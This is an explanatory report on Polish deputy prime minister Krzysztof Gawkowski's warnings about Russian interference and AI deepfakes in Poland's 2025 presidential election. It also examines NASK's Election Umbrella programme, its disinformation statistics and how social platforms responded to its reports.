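# Krzysztof Gawkowski on AI deepfakes, disinformation and Poland's 2025 presidential election

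## Gawkowski's office and his warnings before the vote

Krzysztof Gawkowski, a Polish politician from the New Left party, has been deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs in Donald Tusk's government since 13 December 2023. During Poland's presidential election in May and June 2025, he regularly spoke for the government about Russian interference online. From January 2025 he warned that Russian intelligence intended to sway the vote through disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. The state was also preparing for deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

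### Three offices

Gawkowski's third office is government plenipotentiary for cybersecurity. He used all three titles when signing *Komunikat w sprawie zagrożeń związanych z wyborami prezydenckimi*, an undated notice warning of threats to the election. His deputy at the ministry, Olszewski (2025), told parliament in February 2025 that the minister of digital affairs holds this post, issues recommendations and notices to public institutions, and chairs the government's cybersecurity council on the prime minister's authority. The ministry also supervises and funds NASK, a state research institute that runs one of the country's three national computer incident response teams. NASK's Disinformation Analysis Centre looks for false or manipulated content and reports it to the platforms.

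Olszewski told parliament that the Internal Security Agency (ABW) leads work on the cybersecurity of elections, and that the ministry and the plenipotentiary only take part. Gawkowski does not run the counterintelligence services, so when he named a Russian agency, he was passing on what their officers had found, or what he said they had found.

He still held the first two offices in late November 2026. Rzeczpospolita's interview with him on 19 November, *Polsce grożą kary za niewdrożenie DSA. Gawkowski* (2026), uses both titles. Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent dokonał zmian w rządzie* (2026) also uses both in reporting that he attended a government reshuffle at the presidential palace the next day. Neither article mentions the cybersecurity post, but he most likely still held it too, since the ministry describes it as belonging to the digital minister.

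Gawkowski's party, the New Left, is a junior partner in a coalition led by Tusk's Civic Coalition. Both had candidates for president in 2025, so Gawkowski had a side in the election when he warned the country about interference.

### The election and the Romanian precedent

President Andrzej Duda had served two terms and could not run again. In the first round, on 18 May 2025, Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw and candidate of the Civic Coalition, took 31.36% of the vote. Karol Nawrocki, head of the state's Institute of National Remembrance, took 29.54% with the backing of Law and Justice (PiS), the main opposition party. Sławomir Mentzen of the far-right Confederation came third with 14.81%, and the New Left's Magdalena Biejat won 4.23%. Nawrocki beat Trzaskowski in the runoff on 1 June by 50.89% to 49.11%. The gap was 369,591 votes out of almost 21 million, so Trzaskowski would have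 won if about 185,000 Nawrocki voters had switched to him. Turnout in the runoff reached 71.63%, the highest in a presidential election since 1990 according to *Parasol Wyborczy*, the digital ministry's report on the vote.

The fear of interference came largely from Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024. The Record's *Poland uncovers Russia-linked disinformation campaign targeting upcoming presidential election* (2025) reports that declassified Romanian intelligence described a disinformation campaign on social media, mainly TikTok, trade in stolen login details for election websites, and thousands of cyberattacks. Moscow denied meddling. Poland, like Romania, belongs to NATO and the EU, and it had a further reason to expect interference because it was the main hub for supplies to Ukraine. A state commission's report from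 10 January 2025, published on the Polish government's portal, gov.pl (2025), lists Romania, Georgia and Moldova as cases of Russian interference.

Politicians and columnists in Poland had begun to talk of switching off the platform X before the vote. A Polish security expert, in Radio Kraków's *Unieważnione wybory w Rumunii*, found this "quite funny" and said there was still no evidence that online influence operations had changed voting decisions in any country. This objection concerns the effect of Russian activity, which is much harder to measure than the activity itself, and does not contradict Gawkowski's claims about what Russia was doing.

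### 10 January: a group with links to the GRU

Gawkowski gave his first specific warning of the year in two television interviews on Friday 10 January 2025. He told TVN24, a private news channel, that Poland had in recent days identified a Russian group, "inspired and prepared" by the military intelligence service GRU, that aimed to influence the Polish elections. Florkiewicz (2025) reported the interview for Reuters in *Poland identifies Russian group allegedly aiming to sway elections, deputy PM says*. Gawkowski said the group was spreading false information and recruiting people to break up the cohesion of Polish politics, and that although it was Russian, "it can recruit various people". He said the elections would be "a test of whether Polish democracy will survive".

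He called the group "another one", which implies earlier cases. He may have been thinking of September 2024, when he and the interior minister, Tomasz Siemoniak, announced that the security services had broken up a band of saboteurs working for Russia and Belarus. But those people were accused of extorting and blackmailing Polish institutions, and their case had no stated connection to a presidential campaign. On Polsat News, he spoke of several thousand incidents a day and hundreds of interventions by the security services to stop disinformation. Notes from Poland (2025) reports both figures without explaining what counts as an incident.

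Gawkowski offered very little evidence for this. He did not name the group, publish any account, website or post it had produced, or say how the services had traced it to the GRU. Florkiewicz noted that he gave no further details, and The Record noted that he gave none about the group's strategy and methods. The Russian embassy in Warsaw did not immediately reply to Reuters.

Some of this silence has a legal explanation. Polish law bars the ABW from disclosing its methods and sources, as the ministry later reminded an MP who asked about another case. That explains why the services didn't say how they found the group. It explains less well why not even one example of the group's output was given, since disinformation has to appear in public to work. Showing a post might have alerted the group that it was being watched, but announcing its discovery on national television had presumably done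 that already.

### 18 and 28 January: money on the darknet

Gawkowski gave a more concrete warning eight days later, on Saturday 18 January. He told the radio station RMF FM that Russian services had begun looking online for Poles willing to do "dirty work" for a foreign intelligence service. He said the offers had started to appear on the darknet, a part of the internet reachable only with special software, and promised a lot of money, though he named no sum. According to Polskie Radio's *Gawkowski* (2025), he also said that Poland had never before seen such open recruitment for interfering in an election. He added that Poland was working on the matter with American institutions and that reports on the scale of the recruitment would probably appear before the end of the month.

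On Tuesday 28 January, Gawkowski told Reuters that Russia was offering Polish citizens 3,000 to 4,000 euros to spread disinformation. "This is money directed from the Russian services GRU and FSB," he said in the interview, which Kyiv Post republished. The FSB is Russia's Federal Security Service. He gave the same range to the Polish business site money.pl. He also warned that anyone who accepted would be committing treason and espionage, according to The Record's *Poland accuses Russia of recruiting Polish citizens online for election meddling* (2025).

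On the same day he held a press conference in Warsaw to announce the Election Umbrella, the government's programme for protecting the vote. He attributed the interference to Russian special services, "both civilian and military", acting with "full intent and operational plans". He also said the security services had information about Russian attempts to find people who could influence the campaign from inside the country. *Poland introduces vote protection programme due to Russian influence*, the account of the event by the state news agency PAP, gives no number of offers, recruits or arrests. It also does not mention the reports on the scale of the interference that he had promised ten days earlier.

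The euro figure is the most checkable claim Gawkowski made in January, but it is still hard to check. Nobody published a screenshot of an offer, and it is unclear whether the money was for a month, a single job or the whole campaign. The ministry repeated the figure after the election in its 55-page report on the Election Umbrella, but gave no better evidence for it and, oddly, used it to support a different claim. The ministry first describes NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacker group that pays volunteers to join DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. It then discusses criminal gangs whose activity happens to suit Moscow, and infers that they have indirect ties to the Russian services. As confirmation, it cites "media data" that Russian services offer 3,000 to 4,000 euros for spreading disinformation.

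The ministry does not say which media. In the January 2025 coverage, the figure comes from Gawkowski himself, and his ministry later cited the press for it. The number may still be right, and the ministry may have had secret material that it could not publish. The example of NoName057(16) also makes it more plausible that pro-Russian groups pay recruits. But the report gives no second source for the sum, and it uses the figure to support a further claim about criminal gangs.

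Reports also disagree about when the recruitment began:

- In the Reuters text, Poland had observed the attempts "since the start of the year", which at that point meant four weeks at most. European Pravda's *Poland accuses Russia of using darknet to recruit Poles for election interference* (2025) has the same date.
- Euromaidan Press' *Poland says Russia is trying to recruit Poles to influence presidential election* (2025) puts the start in early 2024, while giving the same Reuters interview as its source.
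- The Record has Gawkowski saying that the malicious activity began during the local and European elections of 2024 and was now growing.

The first date is probably the right one for the darknet offers, because Gawkowski told RMF FM on 18 January about something that had just started. The Record's date concerns Russian influence operations in general, so it does not contradict the Reuters text. Euromaidan Press seems to have misread "the start of the year".

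### April: false reports under CNN's name

Gawkowski gave a third, smaller warning on X on or just before 12 April. He wrote that disinformation about the election had appeared in English in recent days, spread by people impersonating the American broadcaster CNN. The messages concerned possible obstruction of the voting. He said NASK's Disinformation Analysis Centre was following the case and reporting the content, and he asked people to check their sources and send NASK any examples they found. UNN's *Poland is recording the spread of disinformation regarding the upcoming presidential elections* quotes the post at some length. Babaiev's *Poland warns of fake election news, CNN reputation exploited for disinformation* places the messages on English-language parts of Polish internet forums, a detail missing from UNN's quotation.

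This claim is more useful than the January ones because it describes content that people could see, falsely attributed to CNN, which could disown it, and identifies the state unit responsible for dealing with it. In the remarks UNN quotes, Gawkowski did not blame Russia or say how many messages there were or how many people had seen them. UNN does not reproduce any of the messages. Messages in English would also seem a poor way to reach most Polish voters. They may have been meant to make the election look unsafe to foreign readers, though Gawkowski did not say so.

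### What he said about deepfakes

Before the vote, Gawkowski spoke mostly about Russia, disinformation and cyberattacks, and seldom about AI. The Reuters, PAP and Polskie Radio reports of his January warnings do not quote him on deepfakes. The closest mention is in *Russia targets Poland with disinformation* (2025), where the English-language business outlet WBJ summarises the money.pl interview and says that the new protection programme would address fake news, illegal campaign financing and "AI-driven threats like deepfakes". The wording is WBJ's, so the summary shows that the subject came up in connection with the programme, but not how Gawkowski put it or how much weight he gave it.

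His signed notice on threats to the election does not use the words "deepfake" or "artificial intelligence", though it would have been a natural place to raise the matter. It describes two kinds of threat. The first is technical attacks, including attacks on targets with no obvious tie to voting, such as information kiosks in shopping centres. The second is hostile influence operations, including the spread of disinformation, which he describes as calculated to deepen divisions and make people doubt that the election is fair. Deepfakes could be used for this, but so could simpler material such as a crude false headline.

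On 10 January, Polsat asked Gawkowski about Elon Musk, the owner of X, who had been intervening in German and British politics. Gawkowski said that Musk telling Poles whom to vote for would be free speech, but that "changing algorithms" to help someone win would be illegal interference. His worry was about who controls what people see, and it applies to genuine material as much as to fabricated material.

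The explicit warnings about deepfakes came from NASK, the institute Gawkowski supervises. On 18 February it published *Deepfake, influencers and bots* (2025), which lists all three among the biggest threats to the coming elections and mentions images and recordings made with generative AI. In a reply to parliament published by the Sejm (2026), the lower house, the ministry later described numerous pieces of AI-made disinformation in the 2025 campaign, most of which used candidates' likenesses to discredit them. Gawkowski's own warnings had done little to prepare voters for that. He used the language of war, speaking of a "cyberwar" in January, a "digital war" on TVN24 in April, according to New Eastern Europe (2025), and, in early May, an "unprecedented attempt" by Russia to interfere.

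### The opposition's response

None of the reports on the January warnings includes a response from Law and Justice, but Gawkowski still seems to have expected suspicion. On 10 January he addressed his warning to all parties, and on 18 January he promised that every party with a candidate could join the protection plan and that there would be "no censorship". One early question in parliament came from within his own governing coalition. Danuta Jazłowiecka, a Civic Coalition MP, wrote on 17 January to ask, among other things, whether Poland had a strategy against disinformation. Olszewski replied a month later that it had no separate document of that kind.

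The opposition also alleged interference, but blamed others for it. In January, Ukraine's foreign ministry objected after Nawrocki said he did not envision Ukraine in the EU or NATO. The Polish opposition called the objection "election interference", European Pravda reported. On 30 May, two days before the runoff, Dariusz Matecki, an MP from the Law and Justice camp, complained that the state's services had failed to react to unlabelled foreign campaigns supporting Trzaskowski.

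The ministry, not Gawkowski himself, replied to Matecki, and only after the election. Olszewski (2025) wrote on 30 June that the minister does not comment on subjective political opinions based on publications that result from attacks and disinformation, because commenting would serve the attacker's strategy. In the same letter, he reported that a prosecutor had opened an investigation on 9 June. If the matter deserved a criminal investigation, an MP could fairly ask about it, and treating the question as repeating hostile propaganda was a poor way to win over people who already doubted the government's neutrality.

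WBJ's *AI-Generated Fake News May Influence Polish Election* reported that before the runoff each camp accused the other of preparing a last-minute AI fake. Róża Thun, a politician from the governing side, said that Law and Justice might use AI-made content against Trzaskowski. The Law and Justice MP Jan Warzecha alleged a similar plot against Nawrocki by Civic Platform, the largest party in the Civic Coalition. Both camps could point to Slovakia, where a deepfake recording had falsely implicated the opposition leader Michal Šimečka in election fraud shortly before the 2023 election.

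## What the Election Umbrella did and what it found

The Election Umbrella started on 2 February 2025, five days after Gawkowski announced it. His ministry and the interior ministry ran the programme, which covered cybersecurity, work against disinformation, and training. NASK's Disinformation Analysis Centre, which had been monitoring the campaign since January, did most of the work on disinformation. Most of what is known about the Centre's work comes from the ministry's assessment of its own programme, though that report contains enough figures to check.

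### From a suspicious post to a platform

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) describes two sources of material. Its analysts constantly monitored more than 3,000 domains and accounts, on platforms including Facebook, X, TikTok, Telegram and the Polish link-sharing site Wykop. The public could also report content by email or through the website bezpiecznewybory.pl ("safe elections"). PAP reported that Gawkowski announced 4 million zloty (about 920,000 euros) for this site and further money for training. The ministry later counted more than 50 articles written for the site, but did not say how it had spent the money.

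Analysts checked incoming reports. They sent those they judged well-founded to the platform concerned through a reporting system agreed with the company, and raised the worst cases with a dedicated contact there. They also filed ordinary complaints from user accounts. Content that might break the law went to the ABW. Breaches of election silence, the ban on campaigning on election day and in the 24 hours before it, went to the police cybercrime bureau.

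The ministry also held regular "War room" meetings with the platforms and the special services. From March, a separate team at the foreign ministry met in private about once a week to judge whether particular content came from a foreign operation. Eight of the 13 candidates' committees accepted NASK's offer of a secure chat channel for warnings.

NASK's two training sessions for campaign workers drew few people, 12 from seven committees at one and 13 from five at the other. Its online workshops drew 532 participants from 285 local authorities. The ministry and NASK also ran spots about internet trolls on television, radio and the web from 22 April to 16 May. A second series, "Recipe for disinformation", ran on public television until 5 June, four days after the runoff.

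The expert Katarzyna Bernadetta Olszewska discussed the Election Umbrella in Radio Kraków's *Cyberataki w kampanii wyborczej*. The station's summary describes the Umbrella as mainly a way of collecting data, which leaves out the thousands of referrals to platforms. But the ministry had a related complaint, writing that Polish law let the state react to disinformation only after it had appeared. The country's cybersecurity act covers disinformation only when it is directly connected to a cyber incident, so the agencies had to rely on their general powers.

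### What the 27,500 reports were about

Between 1 January and 2 June 2025 the Centre handled about 27,500 reports and accepted about 23,700 of them as well-founded, according to the ministry. About 16,000 of these concerned accounts that the Centre's own analysts had identified as inauthentic and coordinated. Only 3,836 of the well-founded reports, about 16%, were tied to the election.

| Election-related reports | Received from citizens and institutions | Well-founded, from citizens and institutions | Well-founded, from NASK's own monitoring |
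|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January–2 June | 5,105 | 2,785 | 1,051 |
| First-round weekend, 16–18 May | 2,022 | 1,114 | 211 |
| Runoff weekend, 30 May–2 June | 3,071 | 1,234 | 148 |

Citizens and institutions therefore supplied nearly three quarters of the well-founded election reports. About 71% of those reports came from the two voting weekends. Most of what people reported during election silence was others breaking or evading it, for instance by posting a photograph of a marked ballot paper. This may break the election code, but it is hardly disinformation, let alone Russian disinformation. The ministry does not give the number of well-founded reports about actual election disinformation, but it must be lower than 3,836, perhaps much lower.

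The figures also contain a mistake, or at least an unexplained change of method. The two weekends account for 5,093 of the 5,105 reports from outside and 2,348 of the 2,785 well-founded ones. That leaves 12 reports for the rest of the five months, of which 437 were well-founded, which is impossible. The ministry may have removed duplicates from the total but not from the weekend figures.

The ministry's totals look about right. Its figures add up to 6,156 cases, of which 3,836 were warranted. ODIHR (2025), the election observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), obtained data from NASK and counted 6,316 cases, of which 3,955 were warranted.

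### Deepfakes and other AI-made material

Nobody published a count of the reports that involved AI. The ministry names one common type, scam advertisements in which politicians seem to urge people to invest. NASK's incident response team put websites carrying these advertisements on a public warning list.

*Poland's 2025 presidential election* (2025), a brief by CEDMO, a Central European network of researchers and fact-checkers, describes scams that used the likenesses of both Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. Some were deepfakes, and CEDMO writes that some evidence tied the material to Russian disinformation. The brief cites fact-checks of deepfakes, including one in which President Duda seems to say that Trzaskowski hid money and another in which Trzaskowski speaks with the voice of Grzegorz Braun, a far-right candidate. The fact-checkers found that Russians had spread the second one.

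The ministry's report also describes a series of influence operations under letters. The first six are:

- **Operation A** used networks of bots, mainly on X, to spread false warnings in English, including of terrorist attacks in Poland on election day. The ministry counts more than 15,000 accounts and over 100 posts and videos. The material included manipulated video, QR codes and puzzles, which the ministry thinks were there to waste analysts' time.
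- **Operation B** was the work of Russia's Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. It used AI-altered video, bots and pages impersonating Ukrainian institutions, mostly to turn opinion against Ukraine. Only a small part concerned candidates. NASK had more than 400 accounts removed in about six months.
- **Operation C** targeted one presidential candidate and Ukrainian organisations in Poland. NASK found nine domains with AI-altered photographs taken from the candidate's official website. Someone also emailed city offices to request permission for supposed rallies at which Ukrainians would support the candidate.
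- **Operation D** was a network of more than 220 AI-made Facebook pages, many with religious themes that suggest an older audience. People in Armenia and Morocco ran some of the connected websites. NASK thinks they were probably building up the pages to use later or to sell.
- **Operation E** involved local "Spotted" pages on Facebook, where people post neighbourhood news. The pages shared a false post, waited for it to spread, and then edited it to add a graphic supporting a candidate. NASK traced 12 such pages to particular people and businesses and passed the material to the ABW.
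- **Operation F** relied on comments under Facebook posts. The comments linked to a website with false, AI-made articles about candidates' ties to Russian oligarchs, attempts on candidates' lives and a new voting date.

Two further operations concerned Facebook advertisements of disputed origin and graphics from the Polish profile of an international organisation.

AI appears in four of the first six operations, but the ministry describes no forged recording of a candidate like the one in Slovakia in 2023. The AI-made material was mostly filler: photographs, articles and whole pages that a small group could produce in bulk. Operation D may not have been political.

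According to the ministry, NASK had found 176 accounts impersonating candidates by the end of April, and platforms had blocked 169 of them, or 96%. Some had hundreds of thousands of followers. The ministry describes the accounts as reposting content from other accounts and does not say that they used AI. The count stops more than two weeks before the first round, so it leaves out the busiest part of the campaign.

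Much of the political AI imagery came from Poles who openly supported a candidate. CEDMO reports that Agnieszka Soin, a Law and Justice MP, shared a generated picture of young women holding a banner for Nawrocki. Similar graphics with the slogan "Youth for Nawrocki" were popular. On election day, people used pictures as a code to get round the election silence. Roller skates stood for Nawrocki, and Prince Polo wafers or Raffaello chocolates stood for Trzaskowski. Some of these pictures were also AI-generated.

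Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Digital Lessons from Poland's Election*, an article for the magazine Visegrad Insight, Izdebski and Szymik (2025) argued that this was the first Polish election in which synthetic media, AI-generated content and disinformation "defined the tone and reach of digital campaigning". *AI on the Polish Campaign Trail*, by the fact-checkers at Demagog.pl, concluded that AI was a tool and not a game-changer. The ministry's examples fit Demagog's view better, because they show AI making familiar kinds of deception easier, and none of them became a turning point in the campaign.

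### Who was behind it

Of the six operations above, the ministry attributes only Operation B to a named Russian organisation. In *The Masquerade Continues*, Nazari, Kubs and colleagues identify the Social Design Agency as the company that runs Doppelganger, an influence campaign first recorded in 2022. Operation B is therefore very probably part of Doppelganger. Outside researchers also help attribute some of the other operations.

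Operation A closely resembles what researchers call Operation Overload, which they consider aligned with Russia. The false CNN reports that Gawkowski warned about in April may also have belonged to it, since they appeared in English at about the same time. Kyiv Independent's *Russia-linked disinfo campaign stokes anti-Ukrainian sentiment in Poland before June 1 vote* describes an Overload campaign which claimed that Ukrainian refugees were planning terrorist attacks on the election. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that the campaign drew 654,000 views on X but only about 5,800 interactions. Bots may have produced some of both.

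In its contribution to the ministry's report, the ABW found that Russian methods had not changed, a less dramatic account than Gawkowski's talk of an "unprecedented attempt". Russian propagandists and their sympathisers in Poland still picked subjects that already divided people, above all Ukrainians in the country, the war and migration, and adapted them to the current debate. They also tried to undermine trust in the election. The agency's published summary does not mention AI. The scale of activity could still have been unprecedented, but the ministry's report does not establish this because it gives no comparable count of accounts from 2023 or 2024.

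*Polish Election Country Report 2025* (Nazari, Andre and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest outside assessment. It was written for FIMI-ISAC, a network of groups that study foreign information manipulation, and draws on monitoring by 28 organisations. The report lists Doppelganger, Operation Overload, the pro-Kremlin Pravda Network and the Belarusian state broadcaster Radio Belarus as the main foreign operations. It also lists cases with no known sponsor, including a Nigerian clickbait website and a network that seemed to be manipulating TikTok's algorithm.

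They also place much of the blame at home. Polish politicians, particularly on the far right and the conservative-nationalist side, invented personas to promote themselves and spread false information about election procedures. Most of the false claims in CEDMO's catalogue are also domestic, including statements by both finalists. Nawrocki called the government's integration centres "apartments for illegal immigrants", though nobody can live in them, and Trzaskowski wrongly said that the EU's Green Deal no longer existed.

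None of these sources gives a percentage for Russian and domestic content, and a precise one would be hard to defend. For example, according to a popular rumour during the campaign, the authorities would use a "Romanian variant" and annul the election if they disliked the result. The government cited the Romanian case as a warning about Russia, but the case also gave its critics a reason to fear the government. The rumour suited Moscow, but Poles who were suspicious of their government could believe it without any Russian influence.

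### The 17% claim

Near the end of its report, the ministry writes that NASK identified and neutralised over 16,000 inauthentic accounts, "which made up 17% of all conversations" about the presidential election on the main platforms. The ministry does not explain how the 17% was measured, and the rest of the report makes it hard to believe.

More than 15,000 of those accounts seem to have belonged to Operation A. The ministry writes that this operation mainly targeted English speakers and that its content did not spread into Polish-language discussion. The remaining accounts, fewer than a thousand or so, are unlikely to have produced 17% of what Poles wrote about the election. NASK's analysts found the 16,000 accounts through their own monitoring, but the ministry classified only 1,051 reports from that monitoring as related to the election. By that classification, at least 14,900 or so of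 the accounts were unrelated to the election.

The figure might make sense if it covers posts in every language, including automatic reposts. In that case it measures how much the bots posted and gives little indication of what Polish voters saw.

The claim that the bots posted only in English is not entirely certain either. Before the vote, NASK said it had reported more than 10,000 accounts since the start of the year and that they operated in English and Polish, according to TVP Info's *NASK ostrzega przed nasileniem dezinformacji w ostatnich dniach przed wyborami*. Some of the Polish-language accounts may have belonged to Doppelganger. If many of them were part of Operation A, more of that operation's content reached Poles than the ministry later admitted.

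"Neutralised" is also a generous word, since the ministry writes elsewhere in the same report that NASK *reported* more than 16,000 accounts to the platforms. ODIHR records that NASK had reported 14,890 accounts, mostly on X, the platform least inclined to act on reports.

The ministry conceded that the AI of the time could not fully automate the search for disinformation, because so much depends on local context, ambiguity, sarcasm and irony. It wrote that such content was "practically unrecognisable" to automatic systems. This describes a difficulty in understanding what posts mean. The ministry does not explain how its analysts handled the separate task of identifying AI-generated pictures.

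### Effect on the vote

The ministry concludes that the programme worked, citing the interference it detected, the calm election and the high turnout. The last two are weak evidence. Turnout was even higher, at 74.38%, in the 2023 parliamentary election, before the Election Umbrella existed. Both camps also treated the 2025 runoff as decisive for the country's future, which gave people an obvious reason to vote. A campaign that made Poles angrier with each other could have raised turnout too.

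The ministry takes the turnout as a sign of high public trust in the election. ODIHR reports that the Supreme Court then received over 54,000 challenges to the results, though the court found only 21 valid and ruled that they could not have changed the outcome. ODIHR agreed that the authorities had been active against interference, but found their coordination insufficient and their public communication about threats "limited and often generic". The ministry, by contrast, counts coordination among the programme's main successes.

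Nazari, Andre and colleagues judge that the impact of foreign operations "seems to have been constrained" by public resilience, the work of civil society groups and the poor quality of some campaigns. DFRLab's *Election report*, a summary by one of the contributors, makes the same claim without the word "seems".

EDMO's *The Kremlin's Double Game*, an analysis by the think tank GLOBSEC, suggests that some of the efforts failed because few Poles agreed with their message. Doppelganger's bots posted about cryptocurrencies, switched to Polish on the same day and then complained about military spending as "concerned citizens", but 92% of Poles in a GLOBSEC survey supported higher military spending. Maciej Maciak, a candidate who praised Putin in a debate, won 0.19% of the vote. GLOBSEC thinks Russia did better when it amplified existing resentment of Ukrainians. Its polls show that the resentment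 existed, but not that Russian accounts increased it or that it changed any votes.

These assessments are less independent than they look. GLOBSEC and Demagog both contributed to the FIMI-ISAC report, and they also wrote the EDMO analysis and the fact-checks in CEDMO's brief. None of the assessments measured an effect on voting. Nawrocki's margin was narrow enough that a small effect could have mattered, but nobody has shown that there was one. In CEDMO's June poll of 1,003 Poles, 47% thought it likely that Russia had tried to interfere, but that is a measure of public opinion, not evidence of what Russia did.

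The clearest harm to individual voters in the ministry's report involved an app that supposedly showed whether someone had already used a certificate for voting away from home. A Polish association, the Election Control Movement, promoted the app, as did some politicians. Polling officials relied on it to refuse ballots to voters with valid certificates in two cases in the Kraków area, and a similar incident occurred in the Warsaw area. Election commissioners dismissed the officials responsible. The incidents had no stated connection to Russia or AI.

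## What he demanded of the platforms and what they did

In his signed notice on threats to the election, Gawkowski wrote that online platforms had to stop others from using them for influence operations and disinformation, and remove such content without delay. He wrote that the state would "absolutely require due diligence" from them, as well as compliance with the law and cooperation with Poland's cybersecurity bodies. He did not say which law he meant or what would happen to a platform that refused. The only penalties he mentioned were for interfering in an election, which is a crime under article 249 of the criminal code and can also lead to international sanctions.

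Fact-checkers also wanted the government to act. In January 2025, Demagog warned in its *Apel do rządu Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w sprawie działań platform internetowych* that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, was turning away from fact-checking. Demagog called this the latest of several moves by platforms that could seriously weaken work against disinformation before the vote.

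### What the law let him require

The main law on the subject is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. It divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. A national court or authority can order a platform to remove a specific piece of illegal content if national law gives it that power. Each country must also appoint a regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, to receive users' complaints and choose "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first.

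The Commission supervises the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It alone decides whether Facebook, X, TikTok or YouTube does enough about broad risks such as harm to elections, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ireland, where these companies have their European headquarters, shares supervision of their other duties with the Commission.

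The DSA does not itself make disinformation illegal, and most false statements about politics break no other law. Gawkowski could ask a platform to remove a false post for breaking the platform's own rules, but he usually could not order it to. Poland had also not passed the law it needed to use its national powers under the DSA. Gawkowski wrote that the state would "require" due diligence, but he had few means of enforcing it. After the election, his ministry, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, called proper application of the DSA a key opportunity because it offered ways to put pressure on platforms.

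### How NASK reports content

In practice, NASK's analysts made most of the requests. *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak et al., 2026) describes the process and its results. Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak and their colleagues belong to the NASK team that sends the reports, so the paper gives NASK's view of what the platforms should have removed.

Meta gives the analysts a special reporting tool and has 48 hours to consider each report they submit through it. They can follow the status of a report and appeal a rejection, but the tool does not show them the text of their original report, and Meta does not explain its rejections. TikTok provides a similar tool, but it is in English and does not allow appeals. TikTok also provides a Polish-speaking contact for important cases.

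X's ordinary reporting form has no category for disinformation. The analysts first reported a post as ordinary users and then emailed their contacts at X, who passed it to the moderators. Before the election, X added a third contact only for election disinformation. But according to the company's transparency report, only one person on its moderation team was fluent in Polish.

### The 2025 figures

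NASK reported 46,511 items to the platforms in 2025. The platforms removed 5,572 of them (12%), moderated 31,638 (68%) and rejected 9,301 (20%). Kaczmarczyk and colleagues use these words in particular senses:

- **Removed** means that the platform permanently deleted the content or the whole account.
- **Moderated** means that it added a label or note, cut part of a video or suspended the account. It also covers cases where Meta deleted a single advertisement but let the advertiser carry on.
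- **Rejected** means that it refused to act or did not respond within two weeks.

The platforms became less responsive to the public's complaints in the second quarter, when the election was held. They rejected 81% of the items that citizens and institutions sent in, up from 66% in the first quarter. Their overall rejection rate still fell from 61% to 20%, because they rejected only 7% of the items that NASK found through its own monitoring, down from 55%. Those items included bots, which NASK began reporting in bulk that quarter, and the total number of reports rose from 2,366 to 22,642.

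The results also varied greatly by platform:

| Platform | Items reported in 2025 | Removed | Moderated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33,834 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| Facebook | 8,515 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| TikTok | 1,768 | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| Google (YouTube and advertisements) | 1,624 | 9% | under 1% | 91% |
| Instagram | 379 | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Threads | 222 | 9% | 0% | 91% |

Telegram, LinkedIn, Discord and Bluesky rejected all 48 reports they received between them.

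X accounts for 97% of the "moderated" category. The other platforms rejected 54% of reports. X's result consists mostly of suspended bot accounts, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the first quarter, before the mass reports, X rejected 49% of reports. The NASK team thinks X dealt with bots efficiently because they are easier to recognise than false posts, which often can't be judged without knowing the language and context. This may explain why ODIHR, the election observers, had found X the platform least inclined to act.

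NASK reported items that it believed broke a platform's rules or the law, but a platform that rejected a report may have had good reason to disagree. The companies rarely explained their decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often the rejections were justified.

### Election posts

The platforms had promised to give election disinformation priority, but in the first quarter they acted on only 12 of NASK's 168 election reports. They acted on four of the 108 that concerned false information.

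From April to June, NASK sent the platforms 3,812 election reports, and they rejected 76%. Most of the reports (2,656) were about breaches of election silence. The platforms rejected 86% of those and about 52% of the rest. If NASK counted every silence breach as an election report, only about 1,320 reports in the first half of the year concerned other election matters, including disinformation and fake candidate accounts. That figure is a better guide to the size of the problem than the ministry's total of 3,836.

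Meta had promised to moderate false claims about how to vote, but took no clear position on other kinds of election disinformation. It left up posts about the "Romanian variant", the rumour that the authorities would annul the election. TikTok told NASK that it sometimes left false content online to watch the accounts and find the network behind them. That is a reasonable method, but voters keep seeing the content in the meantime.

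The worst example in Kaczmarczyk and colleagues' report is a post on X during the first round, which claimed that people could vote at several polling stations by copying a certificate for voting away from home. The claim was easy to check and encouraged people to break the law, but X did nothing.

X also rejected reports of deepfakes of Trzaskowski, although its rules ban manipulated media that could cause widespread confusion about public matters. Facebook left up a deepfake of a candidate, pictures of invented voters, and AI-made films that mocked candidates. NASK gives no total for deepfakes, so nobody can work out how often the platforms rejected reports of them.

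The NASK team objects to the mocking films because they could discredit candidates, but ordinary satire can do that too. There is a much stronger case for removing a forged recording that viewers might believe than for removing an obvious joke. The distinction matters more when a state institute requests the removal.

### The Facebook advertisements

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, four days before the first round, NASK announced that it had found political advertisements on Facebook that might be foreign-funded. The accounts behind them had spent more in seven days than any election committee. NASK named Trzaskowski, Nawrocki and Mentzen as the candidates concerned, without saying whom the advertisements favoured. According to Radio Kraków, NASK suggested that the advertisements might be a "provocation" meant to harm the candidate they seemed to support.

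The ministry later counted 135 advertisements. Journalists identified them as street interviews in which people praised Trzaskowski or criticised Nawrocki and Mentzen, posted on two anonymous Facebook pages. Brussels Signal's *Polish cybersecurity agency took weeks to probe Facebook attack ads* (2025) reported spending over 30 days of almost 68,000 euros for one page and more than 35,000 for the other.

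At a congress in Poznań that day, Gawkowski spoke of a strong national "cybershield" and said, "We have done everything to make the elections safe." He also said that NASK had acted quickly and that the ABW was tracing the money, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland probes foreign‑funded Facebook ads ahead of vote* (2025).

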